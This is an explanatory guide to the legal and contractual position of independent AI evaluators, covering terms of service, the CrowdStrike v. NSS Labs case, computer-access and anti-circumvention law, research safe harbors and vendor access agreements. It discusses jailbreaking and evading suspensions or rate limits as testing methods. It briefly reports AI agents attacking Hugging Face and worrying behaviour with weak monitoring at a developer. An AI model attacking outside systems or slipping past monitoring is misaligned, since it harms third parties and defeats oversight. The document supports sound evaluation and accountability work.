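*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools, collected between January and May 2025. Users had to indemnify the vendor in 75 of them, and in 64 of those a breach of the terms was enough to trigger the obligation. The terms of 59 explicitly included attorneys' fees. Liability caps often don't apply to indemnities. Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab both exclude indemnities from their caps, so the evaluator in the $300 example could still face a large bill if a third party sued.

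The dispute may never reach a public court. Newman and Sawicki found that 47 of the 86 sets of terms had arbitration clauses, which send disputes to a private decision-maker whose ruling is usually final. Most of those 47 still let some claims go to court, including small claims in 31 cases and intellectual property disputes in 28. Eight exempted suits that seek only an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop. Janitor AI, a chatbot service for role-play, also exempted defamation and computer-fraud claims, which a vendor might well bring against an evaluator.

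Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no AI model creator had sought monetary penalties or an injunction to enforce its terms, and that the only enforcement they knew of was account suspensions. That is reassuring, but a vendor could pursue an evaluator without the public learning of it, because some terms keep disputes confidential. Thirteen of the sets of terms Newman and Sawicki studied required confidential proceedings, and 12 of those also had arbitration clauses. Thinking Machines Lab also requires confidential arbitration.

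### CrowdStrike v. NSS Labs

For an evaluator about to publish, the more urgent danger is an injunction that stops the report. In 2017 the security company CrowdStrike asked for one against NSS Labs, which tested security software. The product, Falcon, was antivirus-type software rather than a chatbot, but the case remains an unusually detailed example of a vendor using contract law to try to stop a bad review.

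In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs to test Falcon privately and report the results. CrowdStrike thought the tests were badly done. It complained, among other things, that they had flagged legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS Labs did more testing to address the complaints. While the companies were discussing a third round, NSS Labs told CrowdStrike that it also planned a public test.

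CrowdStrike refused to take part in NSS Labs' testing, so NSS Labs obtained Falcon through another company, Constellation. CrowdStrike called this a "sham transaction." Its standard terms forbade customers to give outsiders access to the software and banned "any competitive analysis" of it.

CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its test results at the RSA security conference. CrowdStrike asked the court to ban NSS Labs from using Falcon in any public test and from publishing any document "discussing or related to CrowdStrike."

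A US court deciding whether to order a party to stop something before trial considers four things: whether the party asking is likely to win, whether it will otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, whether an order would hurt the other side more, and what the public interest requires. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware found against CrowdStrike on all four.

The private testing agreement barred NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test, but the judge wasn't convinced that NSS Labs had used any. NSS Labs might have broken a promise to return or destroy its copy of Falcon, but blocking the report wouldn't remedy that, and CrowdStrike could seek damages for it later.

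The judge saw no evidence that NSS Labs knew what Constellation's contract said. NSS Labs argued that it never had to click through CrowdStrike's terms to use the software. Most AI evaluators couldn't make this argument, because they accept the terms when they open their own accounts. The judge added that any breach by Constellation had already happened, so there was nothing left to prevent.

CrowdStrike also claimed that NSS Labs had taken its trade secrets. The judge read the report, found no trade secrets in it, and called the claim "tenuous at best." NSS Labs had done black-box testing, in which the tester sees what a product does but not how it works. Most outside tests of chatbots are also black-box tests, so publishing their results is unlikely to reveal a vendor's technical methods.

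The judge thought CrowdStrike could answer an inaccurate report by publishing evidence of the report's errors. NSS Labs had more to lose from a delay, since few people want a review of last year's security software. Reviews of AI models also go out of date quickly, because vendors replace the models every few months. The judge also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act, then two months old, as evidence that public policy favors access to performance assessments. NSS Labs is a company, and the judge did not decide whether the Act voided anything in CrowdStrike's contracts.

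NSS Labs published its report the next morning and gave Falcon a "caution" rating. The report also covered products from more than a dozen other companies, none of which sued, according to CyberScoop's *How a failed lawsuit trailed CrowdStrike into the RSA Conference* (2017).

The judge had decided only that NSS Labs could publish while CrowdStrike's lawsuit continued. The judge had expected a public argument over the test to inform customers, but the lawsuit immediately made NSS Labs reluctant to speak. While CrowdStrike attacked the test in a blog post, NSS Labs' chief executive, Vikram Phatak, said the company was "limited in what we can say" because anything it said might be used in court.

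NSS Labs escalated the dispute in September 2018 by filing an antitrust suit against CrowdStrike, two other security vendors and an industry standards group. NSS Labs accused them of conspiring to block tests of the vendors' products by anyone who didn't follow the group's testing rules.

In May 2019 CrowdStrike and NSS Labs settled both lawsuits between them on confidential terms. NSS Labs retracted its test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon, apologized, and said that the testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled" (quoted in SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing*). In 2017 the judge had described the same results as "likely true and legitimately obtained."

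Because the settlement is confidential, outsiders can't tell how much of the retraction came from rechecking the test and how much from wanting the lawsuit to end. But the configuration error is specific enough to be believable, and it is easy to make when the vendor refuses to help set up its product. If NSS Labs did test Falcon with its main protection switched off, CrowdStrike's complaint about the "caution" rating was fair, and customers waited more than two years for the correction.

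## Computer-access law, copyright law and promises not to sue

Breaking a vendor's terms usually leads to a contract claim at worst. If a test also counts as hacking, the vendor can sue under federal law and the government can prosecute. The two US laws that matter most are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works.

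An evaluator who types questions into a public chatbot from their own account is unlikely to violate computer-access or copyright law. The risk rises when the evaluator starts examining the vendor's servers, another customer's data or locked software.

### What counts as unauthorized access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who access a computer "without authorization" and people who exceed the permission they have. Until 2021 it was unclear whether someone with a valid login broke the law by using it for a forbidden purpose.

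In *Van Buren v. United States*, a Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database, as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* recounts. The Supreme Court sided with him six to three. He was entitled to use the database, so his improper motive didn't make the search a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry," a phrase quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. Under this test, a person either can or can't access a computer, and either can or can't access particular areas of it, such as files, folders or databases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Limits Reach of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) notes that the same test applies to both kinds of violation.

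Someone with an account who asks a chatbot about election dates has authorized access, even if she hopes to embarrass the vendor. Jailbreaking is harder to classify. It gets the model to answer when the vendor wanted it to refuse, but it usually doesn't open any file or account that was closed to the user. That suggests it isn't unauthorized access, though Longpre and colleagues warn that the legal analysis of attacks on AI models is complicated. A prompt that made an AI agent hand over another customer's documents would look much more like unauthorized access.

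In Van Buren, the Supreme Court didn't decide whether a written rule can make access unauthorized or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* says this leaves some doubt about the effect of terms of service and cease-and-desist letters. Its author, who routinely uses the research methods at issue, nevertheless finds less to worry about since the ruling. Breaking the terms of service probably doesn't violate the Act on its own, but a vendor could still argue that it does.

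### What federal prosecutors will and won't charge

The Department of Justice's manual section on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, *9-48.000* (May 2022), bars federal prosecutors from bringing a case solely because someone broke the terms of a web service that anyone can sign up for without human approval, whether free or paid. Most consumer chatbots fit that description.

The department also won't argue that breaking a rule automatically ends a user's permission. Its examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms and creating fictional accounts on hiring websites. This should reassure evaluators who pose as someone else, as the CNN journalists did when they pretended to be planning violence.

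Once a user has received and understood a cease-and-desist letter in which the vendor unambiguously withdraws permission, the department treats any further access as unauthorized. An evaluator who gets such a letter should stop testing and speak to a lawyer before opening another account. An automatic suspension notice is less clear, because it may close one account without making clear whether its owner can use the service again.

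Prosecutors can also charge a user who is allowed into one account on a service but gets into someone else's. They have to prove that the user knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, but a security measure can help prove this even if it failed to keep the user out. A tester who gets past a weak security measure therefore can't rely on its weakness as a defense.

The policy's exemption for good-faith security research covers work on "a security flaw or vulnerability," so it may not cover someone measuring bias or wrong answers. HackerOne runs programs that let organizations invite outsiders to report flaws. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance.

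This gap matters little for ordinary prompting, which probably needs no exemption. But a researcher who gets into the database behind an AI hiring tool to look for evidence of discrimination would need the exemption and might not qualify, since discrimination isn't a security flaw.

The policy is only guidance for federal prosecutors, and the department says nobody can enforce it in court. States have their own computer-crime laws. The policy also doesn't stop vendors from suing, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out.

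### Digital locks and the 2024 decision

As the Library of Congress summarizes it, Section 1201 generally makes it unlawful to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls ..." a copyrighted work. Encryption on a computer program is a typical example of such a measure. The copyright owner can sue, and some willful violations for commercial gain are crimes. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office.

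In the 2024 round, AI researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research, which included work on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs. The Justice Department and members of Congress wrote to the Copyright Office in favor of specific protections for AI research. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Perlmutter found that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the office saw too little evidence that the law was deterring researchers.

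The grounds for that loss were partly favorable to researchers. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy explain that the Copyright Office concluded that several common methods don't, by themselves, violate section 1201. These included using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a suspension, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. A court could disagree, but an evaluator threatened with a section 1201 suit over jailbreaking can now cite an official document in reply.

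The document doesn't protect against other claims. Opening a new account after a ban may be legal under section 1201 but still count as unauthorized access if the vendor has clearly told the tester in writing to stay away. Geiger and Chopra also warn that breaking encryption for AI research probably remains illegal when the purpose isn't security.

Security researchers have an exemption, and it looks likely to continue. It appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and on 28 October 2026 the office said the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair. Renewed exemptions would last from October 2027 to October 2030.

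Requests for new or broader exemptions take longer. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sorts them into ten classes and gives supporters until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. Petitions closed in August 2026, so exemptions nobody had requested by then will have to wait for the next cycle.

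Companies use section 1201 against automated collection. Google, for example, sued SerpApi, which scrapes Google's search results and supplies them to others. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a judge had dismissed the suit but left Google free to refile it. The dismissal is mildly encouraging for evaluators who use scripts to collect AI-written search summaries.

### Which tests carry the most risk

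The table applies these rules to common kinds of test. A court might see some of them differently, particularly jailbreaking.

| Test | Risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Risk under section 1201 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking ordinary questions from the tester's own account | Low, even under a false name | Low |
| Jailbreaking from the tester's own account | Probably low, but unsettled | Low, on the Copyright Office's reading |
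| Continuing after a clear written order to stay away | High | Low, if the tester only opens a new account |
| Opening another customer's account or files | High | Depends on whether the tester breaks a lock on a copyrighted work |
| Probing the vendor's servers for weaknesses | High without permission, though federal prosecutors should decline good-faith security cases | Same as above |
| Breaking encryption on software the tester has bought | Low on the tester's own computer | High, unless the security exemption applies |

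Almost all the evaluations in the news, including those by NewsGuard, ISD and Which?, consist of asking the products questions. Security researchers face the greatest risk under these laws and also have the best-developed protections.

Longpre and colleagues note that knowingly getting a model to produce certain content can be illegal in some places whatever the purpose, especially with image and video generators. Sexual images of children are the clearest case. An evaluator testing whether a product will generate them needs legal advice before entering any prompts, because a vendor's permission can't make the result legal.

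State legislatures haven't done much to protect researchers either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), from the research-protection project Disclose.io, found that ten state bills on the most advanced AI regulate developers but contain no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research. Researchers therefore rely mainly on promises from vendors.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

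In March 2024 Longpre and 22 co-authors proposed that vendors make one promise about lawsuits and another about accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI.

Under the legal safe harbor, a vendor would promise not to sue or threaten anyone doing good-faith research under its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that prohibited the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the vendor would make it known that the research was in good faith.

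Under the technical safe harbor, the vendor would make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate people it had suspended by mistake. It would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. For most chatbot evaluators, the technical safe harbor is probably more useful than a promise not to sue, since vendors suspend accounts far more often than they sue.

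Researchers would also have to stay within the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, and stop testing if they came across other people's data. They would have to report vulnerabilities promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If an evaluator's findings concerned an election six weeks away, that wait could delay publication until after the vote.

The proposal covered any undesirable behavior that a usage policy prohibits, which is much broader than traditional security. It also required that the vendor not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge it, so a researcher could follow the rules and still lose protection if the company decided they had not acted in good faith.

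Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and responded by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research." A summary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Cohere, another AI developer, allowed "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if researchers disclosed their findings, but made no explicit legal promise.

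### HackerOne's framework

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt instead of writing their own promise not to sue. An organization that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized research.

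HackerOne says in its guidance that the framework covers behavior specific to AI systems, such as unintended outputs and ways around safety measures. Adopters shouldn't decide alone whether research was in good faith, and they can't withdraw protection retroactively. If an adopter and a researcher disagree, HackerOne tells them to look to best practices. It names nobody to settle the dispute, so a vendor could still argue its own view in court.

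New programs on HackerOne automatically get HackerOne's older safe harbor for traditional security research, but customers have to choose to switch on the AI version. Switching it on doesn't add to the list of systems open to testing, so a company could adopt the AI safe harbor and leave its main chatbot off the list.

HackerOne didn't name any adopters of its AI safe harbor at launch. The announcement lists Anthropic, Goldman Sachs and General Motors among HackerOne's customers, but that doesn't mean they adopted the safe harbor. Adopters display a badge on their program page, so an evaluator should look for it and read the list of covered systems before testing.

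The promise binds only the organization that makes it, and only for AI systems it owns or controls. If an airline adopts the framework for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model, the airline's promise wouldn't stop that company from suing. Prosecutors aren't bound either, though a statement that the research was authorized would make a hacking charge harder to prove.

The framework protects research, but a vendor that had welcomed the testing could probably still sue for defamation if the evaluator published a false statement about the results. The launch announcement doesn't mention account suspensions, so the framework covers more of the 2024 proposal's legal half than its technical half.

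### What the large vendors offer

OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control of outside research, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI selects the members of its red-team network by application, commissions the work and decides who does it. Some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers can also apply to a separate program on AI safety and misuse. These programs may suit a specialist who wants to help OpenAI, but they are of little use to a newspaper that wants to choose its own test and run it without warning the company.

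Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy is open to people the company hasn't selected, but it covers narrower work. CyberScoop reported that the policy defines good faith as testing for "the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and allows only the minimum needed to prove that one exists. In the policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, but says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. A security researcher could work within these terms, but a test of how often Claude repeats false news stories would be hard to fit into the policy.

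According to the Knight Institute summary, Google's and Meta's legal protections in 2024 covered traditional security research, such as work on unauthorized account access, but not broader safety testing. OpenAI's 2024 wording was broader, but it referred to "academic" safety research, so it is unclear whether it covers campaign groups and journalists. As with terms of service, evaluators should save a dated copy of any policy they rely on.

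### Telling researchers from misusers

Vendors have good reason to be cautious, because someone seeking instructions for an attack and someone testing whether the model provides them may type the same words. If claiming to be a researcher were enough to avoid suspension, misusers would claim it too.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a legal safe harbor should depend on what researchers did, not who they say they are. To be protected, a researcher would have to show afterwards that she had followed the rules. This works reasonably well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a vendor that sees a dangerous request has to decide at once whether to let the next one through.

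For accounts, they suggest that universities, non-profits or government bodies approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for access to its social media data. They acknowledge that vendors might accept only a few partners or exclude their critics, and as an alternative they propose an appeals process with published criteria and outcomes, ideally under independent review.

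Researchers who seek advance approval also give up the anonymity that consumer testers rely on. A vendor that knows which API keys belong to researchers could give those keys a more careful version of the model, and the researchers might never find out. With an appeals process, researchers can stay anonymous until something goes wrong, but an appeal that takes three weeks may come too late to save the study.

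## Publishing under an agreement with the vendor

An evaluator who wants to see more than a customer sees has to negotiate with the vendor. An agreement may give access to unreleased models, training records and staff. In return, the vendor usually gets some control over what the evaluator publishes.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish that conclusion, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the published report. Anthropic said the removals protected confidential information that could help other AI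 developers.

### The terms that decide what becomes public

A confidentiality clause typically covers most of what the evaluator learns inside the company, so its exceptions determine what the public hears. The clause can also limit who checks the evaluator's work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic's October 2026 agreement walls off a six-person METR team from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Those colleagues can presumably comment on the team's reasoning but not on the confidential evidence behind it.

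Advance review lets the vendor read a draft. This does little harm if the evaluator can ignore the vendor's comments, and it may catch mistakes. A veto is much stronger, since it lets the vendor stop the report. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. Anthropic used neither power, and the three METR researchers say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review. But an unused veto can still affect a report, because the evaluators know about it while they are writing.

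How much redaction matters depends on which information the vendor can remove and who settles disagreements. A right to remove "trade secrets" is fairly narrow, while a right to remove anything non-public could cover nearly everything the evaluator needed inside access to see.

Delaying publication can do almost as much damage as vetoing it, because after three months customers may no longer use the product the report would have warned them about.

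A paid evaluator has a reason to want the next contract, even though payment gives the vendor no formal say over the text. METR took no money from Anthropic for its eleven-week study but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The evaluator's main protection is the right to say publicly what the vendor removed or refused to show. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes them as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Without them, readers can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or the vendor redacted the main finding.

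### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on those terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specializes in analyzing their internal workings.

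春夏冬 explains that Anthropic sorts evaluators into three levels. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what the evaluator needs to answer a narrow question and must approve publication. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require it to remove information in certain categories. METR, at the top level, has about the same publication rights as evaluators at the middle level but sees much more. Anthropic's other evaluators are at earlier stages, with less access and weaker publication rights.

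The table compares METR's October terms at Anthropic with the terms that Apollo Research and Transluce have described at OpenAI.

| Term | Anthropic (METR) | OpenAI (Apollo Research and Transluce) |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk team has | An agreed scope; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
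| Information held back | Customer data, legally privileged material and, usually, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| Veto over the report | No | Transluce has editorial control but can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Only set categories, but Anthropic decides what belongs in them | Apollo: confidential information. Transluce: intellectual property and other non-public information |
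| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to speak as they would to colleagues working on alignment risk | Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff say |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether they were justified and what access it had | Both can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. However, it can ask Apollo to remove the evidence for that finding, which may make the finding easier to dismiss.

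The rule on staff conversations could matter more than the redaction clause. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of an engineer's mistaken claims, but it also means that Apollo may need the company's help to publish the most embarrassing things its staff say.

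NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if Apollo's team hears from an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

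Goodfire's arrangement looks more like consulting. OpenAI said that Goodfire's assessments were primarily meant to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, and that Goodfire would publish findings as the work progressed. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that the vendor might one day buy is in a different position from a nonprofit, even if both do careful work.

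Anthropic's October announcement limits redactions to set categories, but METR's two reports of 5 November say that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The eleven-week study had begun in August, two months before the announcement. A reader who assumed that the October terms covered both reports would have expected Anthropic to remove much less.

### What inside access finds

Apollo Research argues for access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company's staff may already have been using the model for months. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses the model. Apollo's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company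 that hosts AI models. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

METR's work at Anthropic gives more direct evidence. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a private version that METR read put the central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but, as METR suggested, "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider could not have made that criticism without reading the private version.

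The difference also matters for safety. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues also agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do serious harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards worked. The private report included examples of worrying behavior and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After seeing them, the reviewers judged the monitoring weaker than the public version implied and recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld.

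A finding can be hard to check even when the vendor gave the researchers access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's study, whereas anyone with an account can repeat ISD's election questions, even if the answers have changed.

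### Whether access softens the report

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants, and the two organizations are too close socially. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to step aside.

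Access can also depend on renewal. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report around the time OpenAI decides how much access to give it next. Similarly, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, is reviewing part of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic will consider giving it wider access afterwards.

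METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators can criticize a vendor and keep their access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the argument inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no." It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that wasn't in Anthropic's report. Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn.

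That is reassuring about Anthropic's tolerance of criticism, at least from METR. It is weaker evidence about evaluators in general, because the public rarely hears from one whose agreement a vendor declined to renew. Outsiders also can't see when an author softens a sentence before sharing a draft, so they may never be able to measure this effect.

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. It would eventually like a pooled fund or the government to pay for evaluations. Neither source of funding exists yet, so Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations. It is also discussing having METR and other nonprofits pay for some of their own. Self-funding removes one source of pressure on evaluators, but the vendor still controls their access.

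Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying so heavily on private judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company's claims against a standard, as an auditor might. METR's November study supports this objection, since METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers were uncertain how to weigh it. Other experts who might have interpreted the evidence differently couldn't see it.

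### Vendors that choose whether to take part

Some comparative tests also depend on the vendors' cooperation. If a vendor can withdraw after seeing its score, the published results will make the products look better than they are. Suppose six vendors score 85, 80, 75, 60, 50 and 40, for an average of 65. If the two lowest withdraw, the average rises to 75, and the vendor that scored 60 appears last, although it outscored the two that withdrew.

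That vendor has a good reason to withdraw next time, and the one with 75 would then be last. But if the evaluator names everyone who withdrew, buyers may suspect that an absent vendor did badly, so a vendor with a mediocre score may do better to stay and publish it. A vendor that leaves before any testing is harder to judge, because it may expect a poor result or have a fair complaint about the method.

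Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. The terms included a "silent exit option." Such an option may persuade a nervous company to join a first attempt, and METR wasn't ranking products for buyers. In a ranking, a silent exit would hide the fact that a vendor had withdrawn, which readers need to know to correct for the missing scores.

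An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the product without the vendor's help, as NSS Labs did with CrowdStrike's Falcon. But it then has to configure the product correctly, and NSS Labs eventually said it hadn't. A better rule for a voluntary test is to let vendors withdraw only before testing starts, publish the score of every vendor that stays, and list every vendor invited.

### Terms to look for in a report

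A report written under an agreement with the vendor should say whether the vendor removed anything and whether the conclusions depend on the removed material. METR puts a short statement about this at the top of its reports. Without one, readers can't tell whether the vendor removed nothing or barred the evaluator from mentioning what it removed.

The report should also say who makes the final decision on redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so someone other than the staff who requested the redactions will see the removed passages, though customers still won't.

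A vendor's refusals can be as informative as its redactions. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how those refusals affected its conclusions. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers had to trust both its judgment and Anthropic's answers.

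If the vendor saw a draft, readers should look for an account of what changed. In May 2026 METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, with an appendix on the differences. METR recommended reading the original.

The report's scope also needs to be stated carefully. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can cover only released models. Transluce may therefore find problems with the internal model that the report doesn't mention.

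Finally, a reader should check who paid, whether the two sides are negotiating further work, and how long the vendor can delay publication. A fixed limit of 30 days is a minor restriction. If the agreement has no limit, the vendor may be able to block publication by delaying it indefinitely, even without a veto.

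## Building a test that can be defended

If a vendor sues over a named report, the evaluator's best defense is usually that the report is true. By the time anyone has to prove it, the vendor may have replaced the product, so the proof has to come from records the evaluator made during the test. The design of the test also limits what the evaluator can truthfully say. A saved answer with the wrong date for Election Day proves that the chatbot gave that answer once, but not that it usually gets the date wrong.

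### What consumer testers do

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, tests thousands of products a year. Its *Research & Testing* describes how staff or anonymous shoppers buy them at full retail price in the same places as other customers. It accepts no samples for its ratings. If a product varies by region, as house paint does, the organization buys it in several parts of the country.

Maria Rerecich, director of electronics testing at Consumer Reports, said in AppleInsider's *Inside Consumer Reports* that the organization sometimes borrows a product but rates the ones it has bought. An AI evaluator could do the same, using a vendor's early access for a preview and basing its score on tests of the public version.

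Rerecich's team writes its protocol, the detailed instructions for a test, before the products arrive. Otherwise testers might choose tests that suit the result they expect, perhaps without noticing. Which? uses the same tests for every product in a category, so no vendor can complain that a rival had an easier test.

The German foundation Stiftung Warentest, which the federal parliament set up in 1964, tests services by using them covertly. This is probably the closest consumer testing comes to evaluating a chatbot. The foundation also consults industry. According to a guide for companies from the Federation of German Industries (BDI), advisory boards discuss the test plan, and the foundation must give written reasons if it keeps a point that most members oppose. With those written reasons, it can show that it considered the objection before testing began.

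An AI evaluator could ask two or three outside experts to criticize its test plan, and keep their comments and its replies. It doesn't have to consult the vendor, which might then prepare the product for the test.

### What to record in an AI test

The table lists what an evaluator should record and the objection that each entry helps to answer.

| Record | What to write down | Objection it helps answer |
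|---|---|---|
| Product | The name customers see, and whether the account is free or paid | "That isn't the product people use for this" |
| Version | The model's name and, where the vendor shows it, the exact version | "We have replaced that model" |
| Date | The date and time of every answer | "Our upgrade came out before your report" |
| Interface | App, website or API | "The API lacks our safeguards" |
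| Settings | Language, location, web search, memory and any added instructions | "No customer sets it up that way" |
| Prompts | The exact words, including earlier messages in the conversation | "You led it to that answer" |
| All runs | Every answer in full, including good answers, refusals and technical errors | "You picked the worst ones" |
| Grading | The rules, each grader's marks and any later changes | "Your graders were unfair" |

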